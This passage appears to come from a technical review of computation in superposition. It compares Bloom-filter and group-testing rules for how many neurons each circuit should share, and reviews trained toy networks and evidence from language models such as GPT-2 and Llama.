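Both this limit and the minimum of z/θ neurons can hold only if T is at most θτ²N²/(2z² ln N), which is N²/(128z² ln N) for thresholds of 1/4. Apart from the logarithm and the constant, this matches the earlier capacity estimate of N²/z², but that estimate came from errors in active circuits, while this one comes from keeping idle circuits quiet. Because the constant 1/128 is so small, sharing neurons beats private neurons only in blocks of more than about 870 neurons with one active circuit, or about 10,700 with three.

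A real network could tolerate a few stray neurons, so these widths are probably larger than necessary. They still fit Linsefors's remark that the construction works when T/N² is low enough, but that this leaves little room for superposition in networks small enough to run on a laptop.

### The rules compared

The table gives S, with the density S/N in brackets. As in the running example, it assumes three active circuits, thresholds of 1/4, and 2.2 circuits per neuron of the block, so T is 557, 5,570 and 55,700.

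| Rule | N = 250 | N = 2,500 | N = 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter: 0.69N/z | 58 (23%) | 578 (23%) | 5,776 (23%) |
| Random disjunct code: N/(z + 1) | 63 (25%) | 625 (25%) | 6,250 (25%) |
| Threshold on the average: 0.059N/z | 5 (2.0%) | 49 (2.0%) | 489 (2.0%) |
| Sparse-code memory: log₂ N | 8 (3.2%) | 11 (0.44%) | 15 (0.06%) |
| Worst overlap: at least z/θ | 12 (4.8%) | 12 (0.48%) | 12 (0.05%) |
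| One shared neuron: at most about N/√T | 11 (4.4%) | 33 (1.3%) | 106 (0.42%) |
| Noise gain below 1: at most N²/(zT) | 37 (15%) | 374 (15%) | 3,740 (15%) |
| Idle neurons stay off: at most τ²N²/(2zT ln N) | none | 1 (0.04%) | 11 (0.04%) |

At N = 250, no S satisfies the last four rows. The worst overlap requires at least 12 neurons per circuit, but the rule of one shared neuron allows at most 11, and the last row allows none. At N = 25,000, the four rows are almost compatible, with a minimum of 12 neurons per circuit and a maximum of 11.

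For multi-layer circuits, the noise estimates therefore suggest an S of a few times z, perhaps growing slowly with log N, and a density that falls roughly as 1/N. A host with relatively few circuits could tolerate a larger S, but this would not reduce the typical error.

### What a low density costs

A small S could make it harder to tell which circuits are active. Group testing has results on this problem because laboratories face similar limits. They can divide a blood sample only so many times, and a test that pools too many samples may dilute an infected sample until the infection can't be detected.

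Gandikota, Grigorescu and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly Optimal Sparse Group Testing*, analysed both limits for designs that may occasionally fail. Without these limits, a good design puts about (T/z) ln 2 people in each test, so that half the tests are positive. In the running example, this would put 129 circuits on each neuron instead of 13.

Suppose each person can take part in at most S tests, where S grows more slowly than log T. Gandikota and colleagues proved that an error probability of at most ε then requires at least

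Sz · (T/z)^((1 − 5ε)/S)

tests, so the number grows as a power of T instead of its logarithm. With one sick person and two tests each, a good design arranges the people in a square and tests every row and every column. For 557 people, a 24 × 24 square takes 48 tests, while ten tests would be enough without the limit.

Their random design with the COMP decoder needs at most about eSz(T/ε)^(1/S) tests. *Near-Optimal Sparsity-Constrained Group Testing* (Gebhard, Hahn-Klimroth and colleagues, 2020) improved on both results. It showed that the "definite defectives" decoder needs about S times the larger of z(T/z)^(1/S) and z^(1 + 1/S) tests, which is within a factor of e of the minimum.

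In the running example, the number of neurons needed falls most steeply at very small S. By Bloom's formula, identifying three active circuits out of 557 with one false positive per hundred inputs takes about 1,400 neurons at S = 2, 340 at S = 3, 100 at S = 6, and 68 at the best choice, S = 16.

In wider blocks, an S of about log₂ N is enough for detection. With N = 2,500, S = 11 and three active circuits, Bloom's formula allows about 5 × 10²⁰ circuits at one false positive per input. If the readout instead averaged each circuit's neurons and applied a threshold of 1/4, the limit would fall to about 2,900, barely more than one per neuron. A low density therefore keeps capacity high only if the readout checks that all of a circuit's neurons are active or the allocation limits how many neurons circuits share.

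When a design has to work for every set of active circuits, the number of neurons required drops sharply once S exceeds z. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* points out that if S is at most z, every circuit needs a private neuron, so sharing saves nothing. With S = z + 1, the required number of neurons drops from T to about (z + 1)√T, and the paper proves that no design can do much better. For example, with three active circuits, 557 circuits need 557 neurons if each circuit uses three, but fit on 100 if each uses four. In general, N neurons hold about N²/(z + 1)² such circuits, so z + 1 neurons per circuit are enough to detect about as many circuits as a host can compute under the multi-layer estimate of N²/z².

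Unreliable neurons raise the minimum S. Gandikota and colleagues proved that if each test result is wrong with probability σ, the error probability with z sick people and S tests per person is at least z(σ/(1 − σ))^S, regardless of the total number of tests, because all S results for one person may be wrong. With σ = 10% and three sick people, an error rate below one in a thousand takes at least four tests per person. Guaranteeing the right answer for every set of z sick people, even with one wrong result, takes z + 3 tests per person, or six when z = 3. The running example has six neurons per circuit, so a full-coverage check could tolerate one faulty neuron.

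A limit on the number of circuits per neuron is more restrictive. If each neuron can serve at most ρ circuits, N must be at least T/ρ even when every circuit has just one neuron. For fixed ρ and z below √T, Gebhard and colleagues found that the exact requirement for large T is 2T/(ρ + 1). Two circuits that both relied on the same single neuron would look identical, so at most one circuit can rely on each neuron alone. Nearly all the others need at least two neurons. *Sparse Combinatorial Group Testing* shows that a guarantee for every active set takes at least (z + 1)T/ρ neurons. With 13 circuits per neuron, T/N could be at most 7 if rare errors are acceptable, and about 3 with a guarantee for three active circuits.

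Aldridge and colleagues explain the loss by noting that a test with few people is almost always negative, so its result provides little information. In the running example, a neuron is on for about 7% of inputs and carries at most 0.37 bits, compared with one bit at half fill. Together, the 250 neurons can still carry 91 bits, more than the 25 needed to identify three active circuits.

In network terms, S is a circuit neuron's fan-out, the number of host neurons that carry its value. The fan-out can stay at a small multiple of z while T grows as N², but the number of circuits per neuron, TS/N, must then grow in proportion to N. If each neuron could serve only a fixed number of circuits, T would be limited to a constant multiple of N.

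### Connection density and activation rate

The activation rate is the fraction of neurons that are on for a given input, while connection density is the fraction of a block that one circuit uses. In the hand-built construction, the activation rate is the fill, which is roughly the density times z, the number of active circuits. GPT-2's 20% activation rate would fit nine active circuits at a density of 2.4%, or 93 at a density of 0.24%, so the rate alone doesn't determine the density.

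Paired neurons further weaken the link between activation rate and noise gain. When both neurons in a pair that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) are on, they add to the activation rate but don't let noise through. For a network that uses such pairs, the noise gain should be calculated from only the neurons that pass on small changes.

An average rate also hides large differences between neurons. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (2022) measured these differences in one layer of T5, an older language model. A few neurons were on about half the time, but about 93.5% were on less than 10% of the time.

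To find out how many neurons a computation uses, researchers run a different experiment, switching neurons off to see whether the output changes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) reports even smaller groups in the language model Llama-3.1-8B. After "an", six neurons, one in each of six layers, make the model favour words that begin with a vowel. Removing them changed most predictions substantially. Keeping only these six, plus four neurons that matter for many kinds of text, largely preserved the predictions, although the six layers have 86,016 neurons. Llama's activation function almost never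 gives exactly zero, so nearly all of those neurons would count as active.

Removing any one of the six neurons did almost no damage, which suggests redundancy, but spread across layers, whereas the hand-built construction repeats each value within a layer. The search also favoured small groups because it considered only the five most influential neurons per layer for each prompt and discarded groups of more than 128. The groups it found could account for at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of new prompts.

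## Do trained networks form such codes?

Training does not always produce the code a designer would choose. Some small networks learned sparse codes that closely resemble Bloom filters or group testing designs, but others learned dense codes or shared no neurons. The loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), the task and the amount of noise seem to explain most of these differences.

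### A learned Bloom filter

In *Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters*, Gibson gave a small network a few tokens at a time, each with its own random positive strength. The network had to assign equal probability to those tokens and none to the rest of the vocabulary. Judging by the numbering in the post's figures, the vocabulary had more than 4,000 tokens, far more than the input vector had dimensions. The network had one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and learned its token embeddings during training.

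The trained input weights fall into two separate clusters, so each token has a small, random-looking set of positions, as in a Bloom filter. The output weights follow exactly the same pattern. When several tokens arrive together, the signals at their positions vary a lot because the strengths differ and some sets overlap. The hidden layer flattens these signals to roughly the same level, which turns a sum into something close to an OR. A token's score then depends on how many of its positions are on.

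The errors also look like those of a Bloom filter. On most inputs, the correct tokens share nearly all the probability about equally. On a few, one false-positive token gets about the same share as each correct token. On those inputs, tokens with all but one position covered get a smaller but visible share.

Like the rotation circuits, this network reads its hidden layer with weighted sums, so partial coverage could have caused many more errors. It does little harm here because the network converts scores to probabilities with an exponential function. If each uncovered position lowers a token's score by g, it divides the token's probability by e^g. With a fill of f, the expected weight of all the idle tokens, relative to one correct token, is about

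T · [f + (1 − f)e^(−g)]^S.

When g is large, this is Bloom's formula, T·f^S. Even at g = 3, where each uncovered position divides the probability by 20, the best fill rises only from 50% to about 51%, and the network needs about 8% more neurons for the same error. The readout therefore acts much like a check for full coverage, whereas the rotation circuits respond when a quarter of their neurons are covered.

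Gibson did not compare the density of the learned sets with Bloom's optimum and lists this as an open question. The formula predicts that about half the positions should be on when the network receives the number of tokens it was trained for.

Gibson also noticed that the worst inputs have tokens whose sets barely overlap, because the union of those sets is then unusually large. The formula implies this, although the usual advice is to keep features apart. In the running example, three active circuits with no neurons in common fill 18 neurons, and two overlaps reduce this to 16. The chance of covering all six neurons of an idle circuit then falls by about half. However, overlap between active circuits is harmless only because this task ignores their values.

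The explanation of the trained network accounts for the false positives, but not yet for how evenly the network divides probability among the correct tokens.

### One hundred features on 50 neurons

In a second group of experiments, the network must output values instead of a yes or no. It has 100 inputs and 50 ReLU neurons, and must output the ReLU of every input. Giving each input its own neuron would cover only half of the inputs.

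The apparent computation in superposition in the first version of this experiment had another cause. Shi and colleagues report that Braun and colleagues (2025) trained such a network and got a lower error than a network that computes 50 outputs perfectly and ignores the rest. Their network also had a connection that carried the inputs directly to the outputs through a random embedding whose directions overlapped slightly. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that this connection was equivalent to adding a small linear mixture of the inputs to the target. Without the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

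In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Francisco Ferreira da Silva and Stefan Heimersheim removed the direct connection and changed the loss. Each of the 100 inputs had a 2% chance of being nonzero, with a value between −1 and 1, so two were active on average. Under the usual squared error, the network still computed half of the outputs well and dropped the others. Under a loss that averages the fourth power of the errors, it computed all 100 about equally well. Its fourth-power loss was 28 times lower than that of a network that drops half the outputs.

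The weights into the hidden layer again form two clusters, one around 0.34 and one around −0.02. The large weights connect each feature to 5 to 7 neurons, 5.5 on average, and each neuron to 10 to 12 features. When the experimenters moved one feature's activations to another feature's neurons, the largest output was always the second feature's, so the set of active neurons identifies the feature.

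The output weights are close to a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard linear method for undoing a mixture as well as possible. Given the sets of neurons, three numbers describe the network fairly well: the weight inside a set, the weight outside it, and the scale of the output. A network built from only these three numbers has 1.13 times the loss of the trained one. The remaining difference comes from variation in individual weights. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of this variation.

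### Why the loss makes such a difference

Training under squared error fails to produce a shared code because no such code can beat dropping 50 of the 100 features when one input is active at a time, and dropping features also avoids interference when several are active. When one input is active with a positive value, all activations are proportional to that value, so a 100 × 100 table describes the output for each possible active input. The perfect table has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Since everything passes through 50 neurons, the network's table has a rank of at most 50, and any such table differs from the perfect one by a total squared error of at least 50. Dropping 50 features gives exactly that error.

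A fourth-power loss penalizes many small errors much less than a few large ones. Suppose each feature uses five neurons and shares each neuron with a different group of nine features. If the network reads each feature by averaging its five neurons, an active feature with the value 1 causes an error of 1/5 in 45 idle outputs. Dropping half the features instead gives an average loss of 0.5 under either a squared or a fourth-power loss. The errors from sharing add up to 1.8 when squared, but only 0.072 when raised to the fourth power.

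The network can reduce the loss further by shrinking all its outputs. If it multiplies them by c, the total cost is about

(1 − c)⁴ + 0.072c⁴,

which is lowest at c = 0.71. This is about 20 times lower than the cost of dropping half the features. The trained network does shrink its outputs, but only to about 0.81 of the correct value, and its advantage is 28-fold. A pseudoinverse removes some of the interference that simple averaging leaves in, so it makes sense that the real network does somewhat better.

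The same reasoning gives a threshold for the exponent. If two features share a neuron with probability about S²/N, and a shared neuron causes an error of 1/S, the average error raised to the power q is about

S^(2 − q)/N.

At q = 2, the redundancy S cancels, as it did in the noise estimate for multi-layer circuits. When q is above 2, spreading a feature over more neurons reduces the loss, at least until features start to share several neurons. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all led to evenly shared errors.

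Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found the same split between the two losses in a larger experiment on 400 small networks with widths up to 400. They measured how many features can be active before a weighted sum with a threshold can no longer reliably tell whether some particular feature is on. This limit fell to 1 under squared error but grew with width under fourth-power loss, reaching 10.5 at a width of 400, close to the 10.8 they had predicted from the smaller networks.

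That limit covers every possible set of active features, so it belongs with the strict guarantees of group testing, which allow at most roughly as many active features as the square root of the width, or 20 for 400 neurons. Training under this loss produces good codes, but their advantage over random codes of the same size was modest and shrank from 42% at the smallest width to 18% at the largest.

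### How many neurons per feature?

The 5 to 7 neurons per feature in the 50-neuron network amount to a density of about 11%. Half the active inputs are negative and should produce no output, so about one positive feature is active at a time. For that case, Bloom's formula gives a much higher optimum of 35 neurons per feature, but the formula is for a yes-or-no readout, while this network has to output values.

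A calculation based on the loss comes much closer. The table shows the average interference that one active feature with value 1 causes in one idle feature, for 100 features on 50 neurons. The readout averages over each feature's set of neurons. In the last column, no two features share more than one neuron.

| Neurons per feature | Mean square, random sets | Mean fourth power, random sets | Mean fourth power, limited overlap |
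|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.0200 | 0.0101 |
| 2 | 0.020 | 0.0057 | 0.0038 |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.0035 | 0.0019 |
| 4 | 0.024 | 0.0030 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.027 | 0.0029 | 0.0007 |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.0031 | impossible |
| 7 | 0.035 | 0.0035 | impossible |

For random sets, the fourth power is lowest at five neurons per feature. With limited overlap, using more neurons per feature is always better, but the packing bound limits the number to five. If any two sets can share at most one neuron, 50 neurons allow at most 122 sets of five or 81 sets of six.

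Experiments with hand-designed codes are consistent with this. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced the trained sets with random ones and with balanced ones, in which every neuron serves the same number of features. They then exchanged neurons between sets to reduce the squared overlaps. The table gives the loss relative to the trained network, for five neurons per feature.

| Code | Before reducing overlaps | After reducing overlaps |
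|---|---|---|
| Random sets | 1.90 | 1.36 |
| Balanced sets | 1.67 | 1.12 |

Five neurons per feature, with balanced sets and reduced overlaps, gave the lowest loss of all the set sizes tried, slightly lower than that of the three-number network built on the trained sets. In a balanced code the total overlap is fixed, so the sum of the squared overlaps is smallest when no two features share more than one neuron. The hand-built rotation network follows the same rule.

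The trained code is right at the limit that rule allows. Fifty neurons form 1,225 pairs, and the trained sets together contain at least that many. Since some sets have seven neurons, a few pairs of features must share more than one neuron.

Several rules for how the density scales agree at 50 neurons, so results at that size alone cannot distinguish them. The next table adds a network ten times as large, again with one positive feature active at a time.

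| Rule for neurons per feature | 100 features, 50 neurons | 1,000 features, 500 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Bloom filter: 0.69N/z | 35 | 347 |
| Random disjunct code: N/(z + 1) | 25 | 250 |
| Sparse-code memory: log₂ N | 6 | 9 |
| At most one shared neuron | 5 | 16 |
| Lowest fourth-power interference, random sets | 5 | about 14 |
| Trained network | 5 to 7 | unknown |

The logarithm fits the small network well, but probably by coincidence. In a sparse-code memory, the logarithm arises because stored connections crowd each other, and idle inputs cause no such crowding in a network with one hidden layer. The interference calculation instead predicts growth with the square root of the width, so the density should fall, but more slowly than in a multi-layer host.

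Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and its errors were also evenly spread. At that size they checked only the errors, not each feature's set of neurons. Counting the neurons per feature in that network would be an easy way to tell these rules apart.

### Dense codes for pairs of inputs

Some networks share neurons without learning a sparse code. *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of inputs, the task for which Hänni and colleagues had proposed sparse random connections. The networks learned a dense solution, in which every neuron contributes to every output.

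A simplified design shows how a dense layer can do this, though the trained weights may not match it in detail. Each neuron has a random weight of +1 or −1 for every input, and no bias. The readout for the AND of inputs a and b adds the outputs of the neurons that give a and b weights of the same sign, subtracts the outputs of those that give them opposite signs, and multiplies the result by 2/n, where n is the number of neurons.

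- If a and b are both on, the quarter of the neurons with two positive weights output 2, and the rest output 0. The reading is about 1.
- If only a is on, half the neurons output 1. About as many of these have a positive weight for b as a negative one, so the reading is about 0.
- If a and some third input are on, the signs for b are again random, and the reading is about 0.

The error arises because the random signs don't cancel exactly. With two inputs on and n neurons, a pair that should read 0 has an error of about 2/√n, or 0.02 for 10,000 neurons.

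The sparse construction reads a pair of inputs using only the neurons connected to both, about 25 of the 10,000 in the earlier example. When one input of the pair and a third input are on, its typical error is 0.07. Even at the best connection probability, this error falls only as the inverse cube root of n. The dense layer does better because all the neurons contribute to each reading, and positive and negative errors cancel.

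But this advantage holds only when few inputs are on. If a third input is on along with a and b, the dense reading falls from 1 to about 1/2, because the extra input moves many neurons away from the bend in the ReLU, which produces the AND. Training could partly compensate with other weights and biases. In the sparse construction, the neurons shared by a and b still output at least 1, whatever else is on.

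The task also makes a dense solution easier, because the layer has to compute every pair instead of a chosen list. Shi and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Adler, Dan Alistarh and Shavit of two-layer networks trained on chosen lists of ANDs. In that study, the signs of the learned weights showed recognisable channels, which are sets of neurons through which the inputs of one AND reach its output. Different channels share neurons, so one AND's inputs can partly switch on another AND. Errors should therefore be most likely where channels overlap most, as in the other sparse codes.

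### Noise and depth

The dense design is also very sensitive to noise in its inputs. If each of 1,000 inputs carries an independent error of about 0.05, a neuron connected to all of them has a total error of about 1.6, nearly as large as the signal of 2. A neuron connected to 5% of them has a total error of only about 0.35, and with a bias of −1 it stays off unless at least one of its inputs is really on.

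This fits a preliminary finding by Linda Linsefors that adding noise during training leads to sparse connections. It also helps explain why the dense and sparse results disagree. Newgas's networks computed a single layer of ANDs, and when the inputs are clean, a dense code loses nothing by reading all of them. A middle layer of a multi-layer host always receives interference from the layer before it, so the reasons for sparse connections should be stronger there.

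The trained 50-neuron network gives weaker evidence about noise. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim passed the 100 features through a fixed random embedding of 1,000 dimensions, where the features' directions barely overlap, training produced the same code. With only 50 dimensions, the directions overlap a lot, so the inputs interfere before they reach the neurons. The spread of errors across features, relative to the average error, then rose from 3% to 20%, compared with almost 100% under squared error. The network still seemed to serve all the features, but the experimenters did not check whether it used the same kind of sparse code.

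None of these trained networks passes shared values through several layers, so none tests the noise that returns from idle circuits. It is also unknown whether training would produce anything like the error-correction layers of Hänni and colleagues. The sparse sets in the one-layer networks have a different cause from the low density recommended for deep hosts. They make full coverage rare in the Bloom network and keep individual errors small in the 50-neuron network.

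The choice of loss could matter in a similar way for larger models. Language models train on a loss based on the logarithm of the probability of the correct token, rather than on squared or fourth-power error. Gibson's task used this kind of logarithmic loss and led to sharing, so the result for squared error is no reason to expect language models to avoid sharing.

### Evidence from language models

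For language models, there is some evidence of shared representations but very little about shared circuits.

The closest match to a Bloom filter is in attention heads, the parts of a language model that look up information from earlier tokens. *The Anxiety of Influence* (Balogh, 2026) identifies heads in the small language models GPT-2 and Pythia that respond when the current token has appeared before. One head's false-positive rate follows Bloom's formula as the number of different tokens grows. The study covers the heads' behavior and leaves their weights for later work. Because an attention head compares the current token with each earlier one separately, this curve could arise without shared neurons.

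The output layers of language models look more like random dense directions than sparse sets. Shi and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues (2025) treated each token as a feature and measured the interference between tokens in this layer. In a toy model with random directions, the average squared overlap is 1/m at width m, and the loss falls in proportion to it. Across real language models, the loss fell as about m^(−0.91). Bloom-filter errors would fall exponentially with width, so this result doesn't suggest that they dominate the loss, though many other things also improve as models grow.

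Borobia and colleagues compared 40 published weight matrices from language models with random codes of the same shape. Twenty-four came from sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few directions from a large set. The other 16 contained the output weights of a model's neurons. With the best possible linear readout, every trained matrix had more interference than its random counterpart. Their interference exceeded the theoretical minimum by 0.6% to 20%, compared with at most 0.05% for the random codes.

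The excess interference seems to come from what the models learned. Sparse autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one model came within 0.7% of the minimum in all ten layers tested. So real features are probably spread less evenly than in the random codes that the capacity formulas assume, and the guaranteed number of active features is smaller. Failure became certain in every matrix with 4 to 40 fewer active features than in a random code. But these are worst cases, and minimum interference doesn't prove that a code is good, because even a code that gives two features exactly the same direction can reach the minimum.

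Ordinary training also appears to spread computations more widely than necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained language models in which each neuron could connect to only a few channels. The circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same performance on a set of simple tasks. The sparse circuits in a hand-built host may therefore be a poor guide to how an ordinary language model arranges the same computation.

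Being able to read a function from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model computes it in superposition. A wide random layer already makes every AND readable, so a successful readout could detect something the model never uses, as Shi and colleagues point out. To show that later layers depend on the function, researchers must change the activations and observe the effect, as in the test that moved activations between sets of neurons.

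The most direct but least certain evidence about capacity is Lucius Bushnaq's early impression that a layer of GPT-2 Small rarely has more rank-one parts than neurons. A rank-one part of a weight matrix computes one weighted sum of the inputs and writes the result in one direction. If each part did a separate computation, a layer computing in superposition would normally have more parts than neurons. Better methods could change this impression, since a method that merges several small parts into one would undercount them.

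The impression is at least compatible with the noise estimate for multi-layer circuits. If ten circuits are active and the typical error must stay below 0.1, then by this estimate sharing neurons is better than giving each circuit its own only when each block has more than 11,000 neurons. Each of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers has only 3,072. This does not rule out sharing, because a language model can tolerate larger errors in some circuits and need not work like the hand-built host. But if the model does contain more circuits than it could fit separately, then probably either those circuits are shallow or the model has a better way to control noise.

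## What happens when circuits are not independent?

The noise and collision formulas assume that different circuits have unrelated neurons, weights and activity. Real circuits probably violate all three assumptions. Errors can then add up instead of cancelling, but some regularities also reduce the number of neurons a network needs.

### Repeated neighbours

An active circuit leaks noise into its idle neighbours, which can pass it back in the next layer. The noise estimate assumes that few of them do, because a circuit's neighbours change from layer to layer. Linsefors and Bushnaq did not notice this condition until they wrote the code.

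In the running example, an active circuit with the value 1 has about 74 idle neighbours, each with an error of 1/6. If the next layer uses a new random assignment, about ten of them share a neuron with the active circuit again. Each returns an error of 1/36 with a random sign, so the typical total is √10/36, or about 0.09. If the assignment stays the same, all 74 share a neuron with it again, and the typical total is √74/36, or about 0.24.

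The difference grows with width. With a fixed assignment, a circuit's own signal comes back as a mean squared error of about T/(NS²) instead of T/N². For a fixed S, the number of circuits could then grow only in proportion to N, so the quadratic capacity depends on changing the neighbours.

Errors can also be correlated across layers. If the neighbours and their weights never change, every layer may produce the same error. Four identical errors add up to four times the size of one, while four unrelated errors typically add up to twice that size.

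The construction therefore uses the same list of neuron sets in every layer but randomly reassigns the sets to circuits from layer to layer. A circuit might use neurons 0, 7, 14, 21, 28 and 35 in one layer and 3, 16, 29, 42, 55 and 68 in the next. Any two circuits still share at most one neuron per block.

Within a layer, the rotation host uses the same assignment in all four blocks, which helps because the correlated errors cancel. A circuit's on-indicator is the difference between two averages, one from each of two blocks, which are normally 1.5 and 0.5. If another active circuit shares a neuron with it in both blocks, the averages rise to 1.83 and 0.83, and the difference is still 1. If the two circuits overlapped only in the first block, the difference would be 1.33.

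### Circuits with similar weights

The rotation circuits are identical except for their angles, so much of their interference has the same sign. In the running example, each connection carries the weights of 0.32 circuits on average. If the host added up all the circuits' weights, one active circuit would add an average of 0.32 to the on-signal of every on-indicator neuron in the next layer. That is above the threshold of 0.25, so a typical idle neuron would switch on. With three active circuits, the stray signal would be 0.96, and most of the host would appear fully on. To prevent this, zTS²/N² would have to stay below the threshold, which is the Willshaw limit again.

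The experimenters avoided the problem by splitting each circuit's weights into the average over all circuits and the circuit's own deviation from it. The deviations average to zero, so the host can add them as before. The average weights enter the host only once, multiplied by a separate table of connection strengths:

- A connection that at least one circuit uses has strength 1/S, however many circuits use it.
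- A connection that no circuit uses has a small negative strength, chosen so that one circuit's signal has no effect on other circuits on average.

In the running example, the circuits use about 27% of the connections, each with a strength of 0.167, so the rest must be about −0.06. An active circuit still receives the average weights at exactly full strength, because every connection between its old and new neurons is positive. The table is essentially a Willshaw grid with a negative number in place of each zero.

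Balancing removes only the average interference, not the variation between neurons that started the cascade of false activations.

### Circuits that run together

Whether two circuits that often run together should share neurons depends on what the next layer reads. Suppose a block has 20 neurons, each circuit uses four, and two active circuits have values 0.8 and 0.5. The table shows how often the two active circuits together would cover all four neurons of a random idle circuit and what values a linear readout would give.

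| Neurons shared | Neurons on | Idle circuit covered | First value (true 0.8) | Second value (true 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1.4% | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 7 | 0.7% | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.3% | 1.05 | 0.90 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.02% | 1.30 | 1.30 |

For a yes-or-no check, overlap reduces false positives, as Gibson noticed in the trained Bloom-type network. If two circuits share two of their four neurons, each time both run there are about 1.1 fewer false positives among 100 idle circuits. But overlap also makes the two circuits easier to confuse. If the first runs with an unrelated third circuit, the second appears active 3.2% of the time, compared with 0.02% without overlap. If the two share all four neurons, the next layer can't distinguish between them.

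The benefit also requires neurons that are either on or off, regardless of how many active circuits share them. If neurons add their inputs instead, two four-neuron circuits with the value 1 produce a total activation of 8 however much they overlap. Sharing two neurons leaves the average interference unchanged but raises the sum of squared activations from 8 to 12, so the interference in idle circuits varies more.

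When the values matter, circuits that run together should have separate neurons. In the prime-step method, up to 41 circuits can use the same step size without sharing neurons, and circuits on parallel lines in the Kautz–Singleton construction also share none. A designer could give each group of related circuits one step size and move the whole group to another step size in the next layer. By the experimenters' formula, separating three active circuits would remove all of the predicted error on the first rotation and about a third of it on the fifth, where the rest comes back from idle circuits.

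If the features' values are correlated, interference can help. Suppose two features always have the same value, and a network stores both in one number with a weight of 1/√2 each. Reading either feature with the same weight gives half the first value plus half the second, which equals the value they share. The method would fail if only one feature were on, because both would then read as half on.

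*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson et al., 2026) reports this effect in trained networks. The networks compressed and then rebuilt lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage from Wikipedia. Words that tend to occur together got similar directions, so "December" helped to rebuild "Christmas", and the months formed a circle. A ReLU still removed many of the remaining false positives.

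The networks relied most on patterns of co-occurrence between features when compression was strong or when training penalised large weights. Keeping 10,000 features distinct takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while storing only the m main patterns takes about m. With 200 stored numbers, words formed clear clusters by meaning. The clusters weakened with 800 numbers, but returned when large weights were penalised.

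These networks only stored features, and the effect requires correlated values. Two rotation circuits with unrelated vectors could not help each other in this way, even if they always ran together.

### Facts that share an answer

Circuits can also overlap in what they do. The rotation experimenters describe a language model that stores both the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris and the fact that Paris is the capital of France. The model doesn't need separate circuits for these facts, because it never has to distinguish their outputs. One circuit could handle many sequences that end in "Paris", and interference between them would push towards the right answer. They stress that this is speculation, but it might explain how a model can store many more facts than it can fit independent circuits.

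Suppose a model knows 10,000 facts with 500 different answers. We could count 10,000 circuits, one per fact, or 500, one per answer. Either way, the model has to store which answer belongs to each fact. If the pairings follow no pattern, this takes 10,000 × log₂ 500, or about 90,000 bits, and the parameter-counting limit still applies. At eight bits per weight, that is about 11,000 weights, whereas 10,000 separate circuits of width 4 would have 160,000 weights in every layer. The number of facts a model knows is therefore a poor estimate of how many independent circuits it contains.

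### Group testing when activity is clustered

A disjunct code works for every set of up to z active circuits, so correlations between them can't break its guarantee. Random codes also tolerate correlations well. Aldridge and colleagues point out that the proofs for simple decoders such as COMP are for one fixed set of active items, averaged over random designs. The same number of tests is therefore enough for any pattern of activity, as long as the number of active items stays close to z.

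A host has only one assignment, however, so correlated activity can concentrate the failures. If only 100 different sets of circuits ever run, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing, there is a 63% chance that at least one set fails every time it runs.

Clustering can also reduce the number of neurons needed, because fewer sets are possible. Nikolopoulos, Srinivasavaradhan and colleagues (2020), in *Group testing for connected communities*, studied infections that cluster in families. If k of F families are infected, and each of those has m infected members out of M, the counting bound becomes

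log₂ C(F, k) + k · log₂ C(M, m).

Suppose 560 circuits are divided into 56 groups of ten, and the five active circuits all belong to the same group. The bound is then 14 tests, compared with 39 if any five circuits could be active.

Their single-round design achieves much of this saving with COMP. Some tests identify the infected families, and others pool members of different families who have the same position on their family's list. In a host network, about 23 neurons could identify the active group with one false positive per thousand inputs, and ten more could represent the ten positions. The total would be about 33 neurons, compared with about 138 for an ordinary Bloom filter. Each circuit would use about 16 of the group neurons and one position neuron.

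A ReLU neuron could check whether all 17 of a circuit's neurons are on, so this design needs no outside decoder. But averaging would fail badly, because an idle member of the active group has at least 16 of its 17 neurons on. If two groups were active, they could also turn on each other's position neurons. The full design reduces this risk by using several sets of position tests and dividing the families among them.

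Nikolopoulos and colleagues simulated 200 families of five. Their design missed no infected people and had a false-positive rate of about 1%. An ordinary code with the same number of tests did up to 5.5 percentage points worse when most members of infected families were infected. They also tried the ordinary code with a different decoder, belief propagation, which repeatedly exchanges probabilities between people, families and tests. This worked better when more tests were available, but a host network would need an outside decoder or many extra layers to run it. *Group testing for overlapping communities* (2020) reports savings of 30% to 65% when people can belong to several groups and either the tests or the decoder use the group structure.

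Other methods depend even more on the decoder. *Model-Based and Graph-Based Priors for Group Testing* (Lau, Scarlett and Sun, 2022) describes the dependencies between items with a graph. Its decoder looks for the most probable set that fits the test results. This works with any test design, but the decoder must solve a new optimisation problem for each input.

If all possible active sets are known in advance, each set only needs to turn on a different pattern of neurons. *Group Testing in Arbitrary Hypergraphs and Related Combinatorial Structures* (De Bonis, 2023) shows that order (z/p) · log E tests are enough, where E is the number of possible sets and, for any two of them, each has at least p items that the other lacks. When p is close to z, this avoids the factor z² in the usual guarantee. However, as with z-separable codes, the decoder has to compare the whole pattern with the list of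 possible sets.

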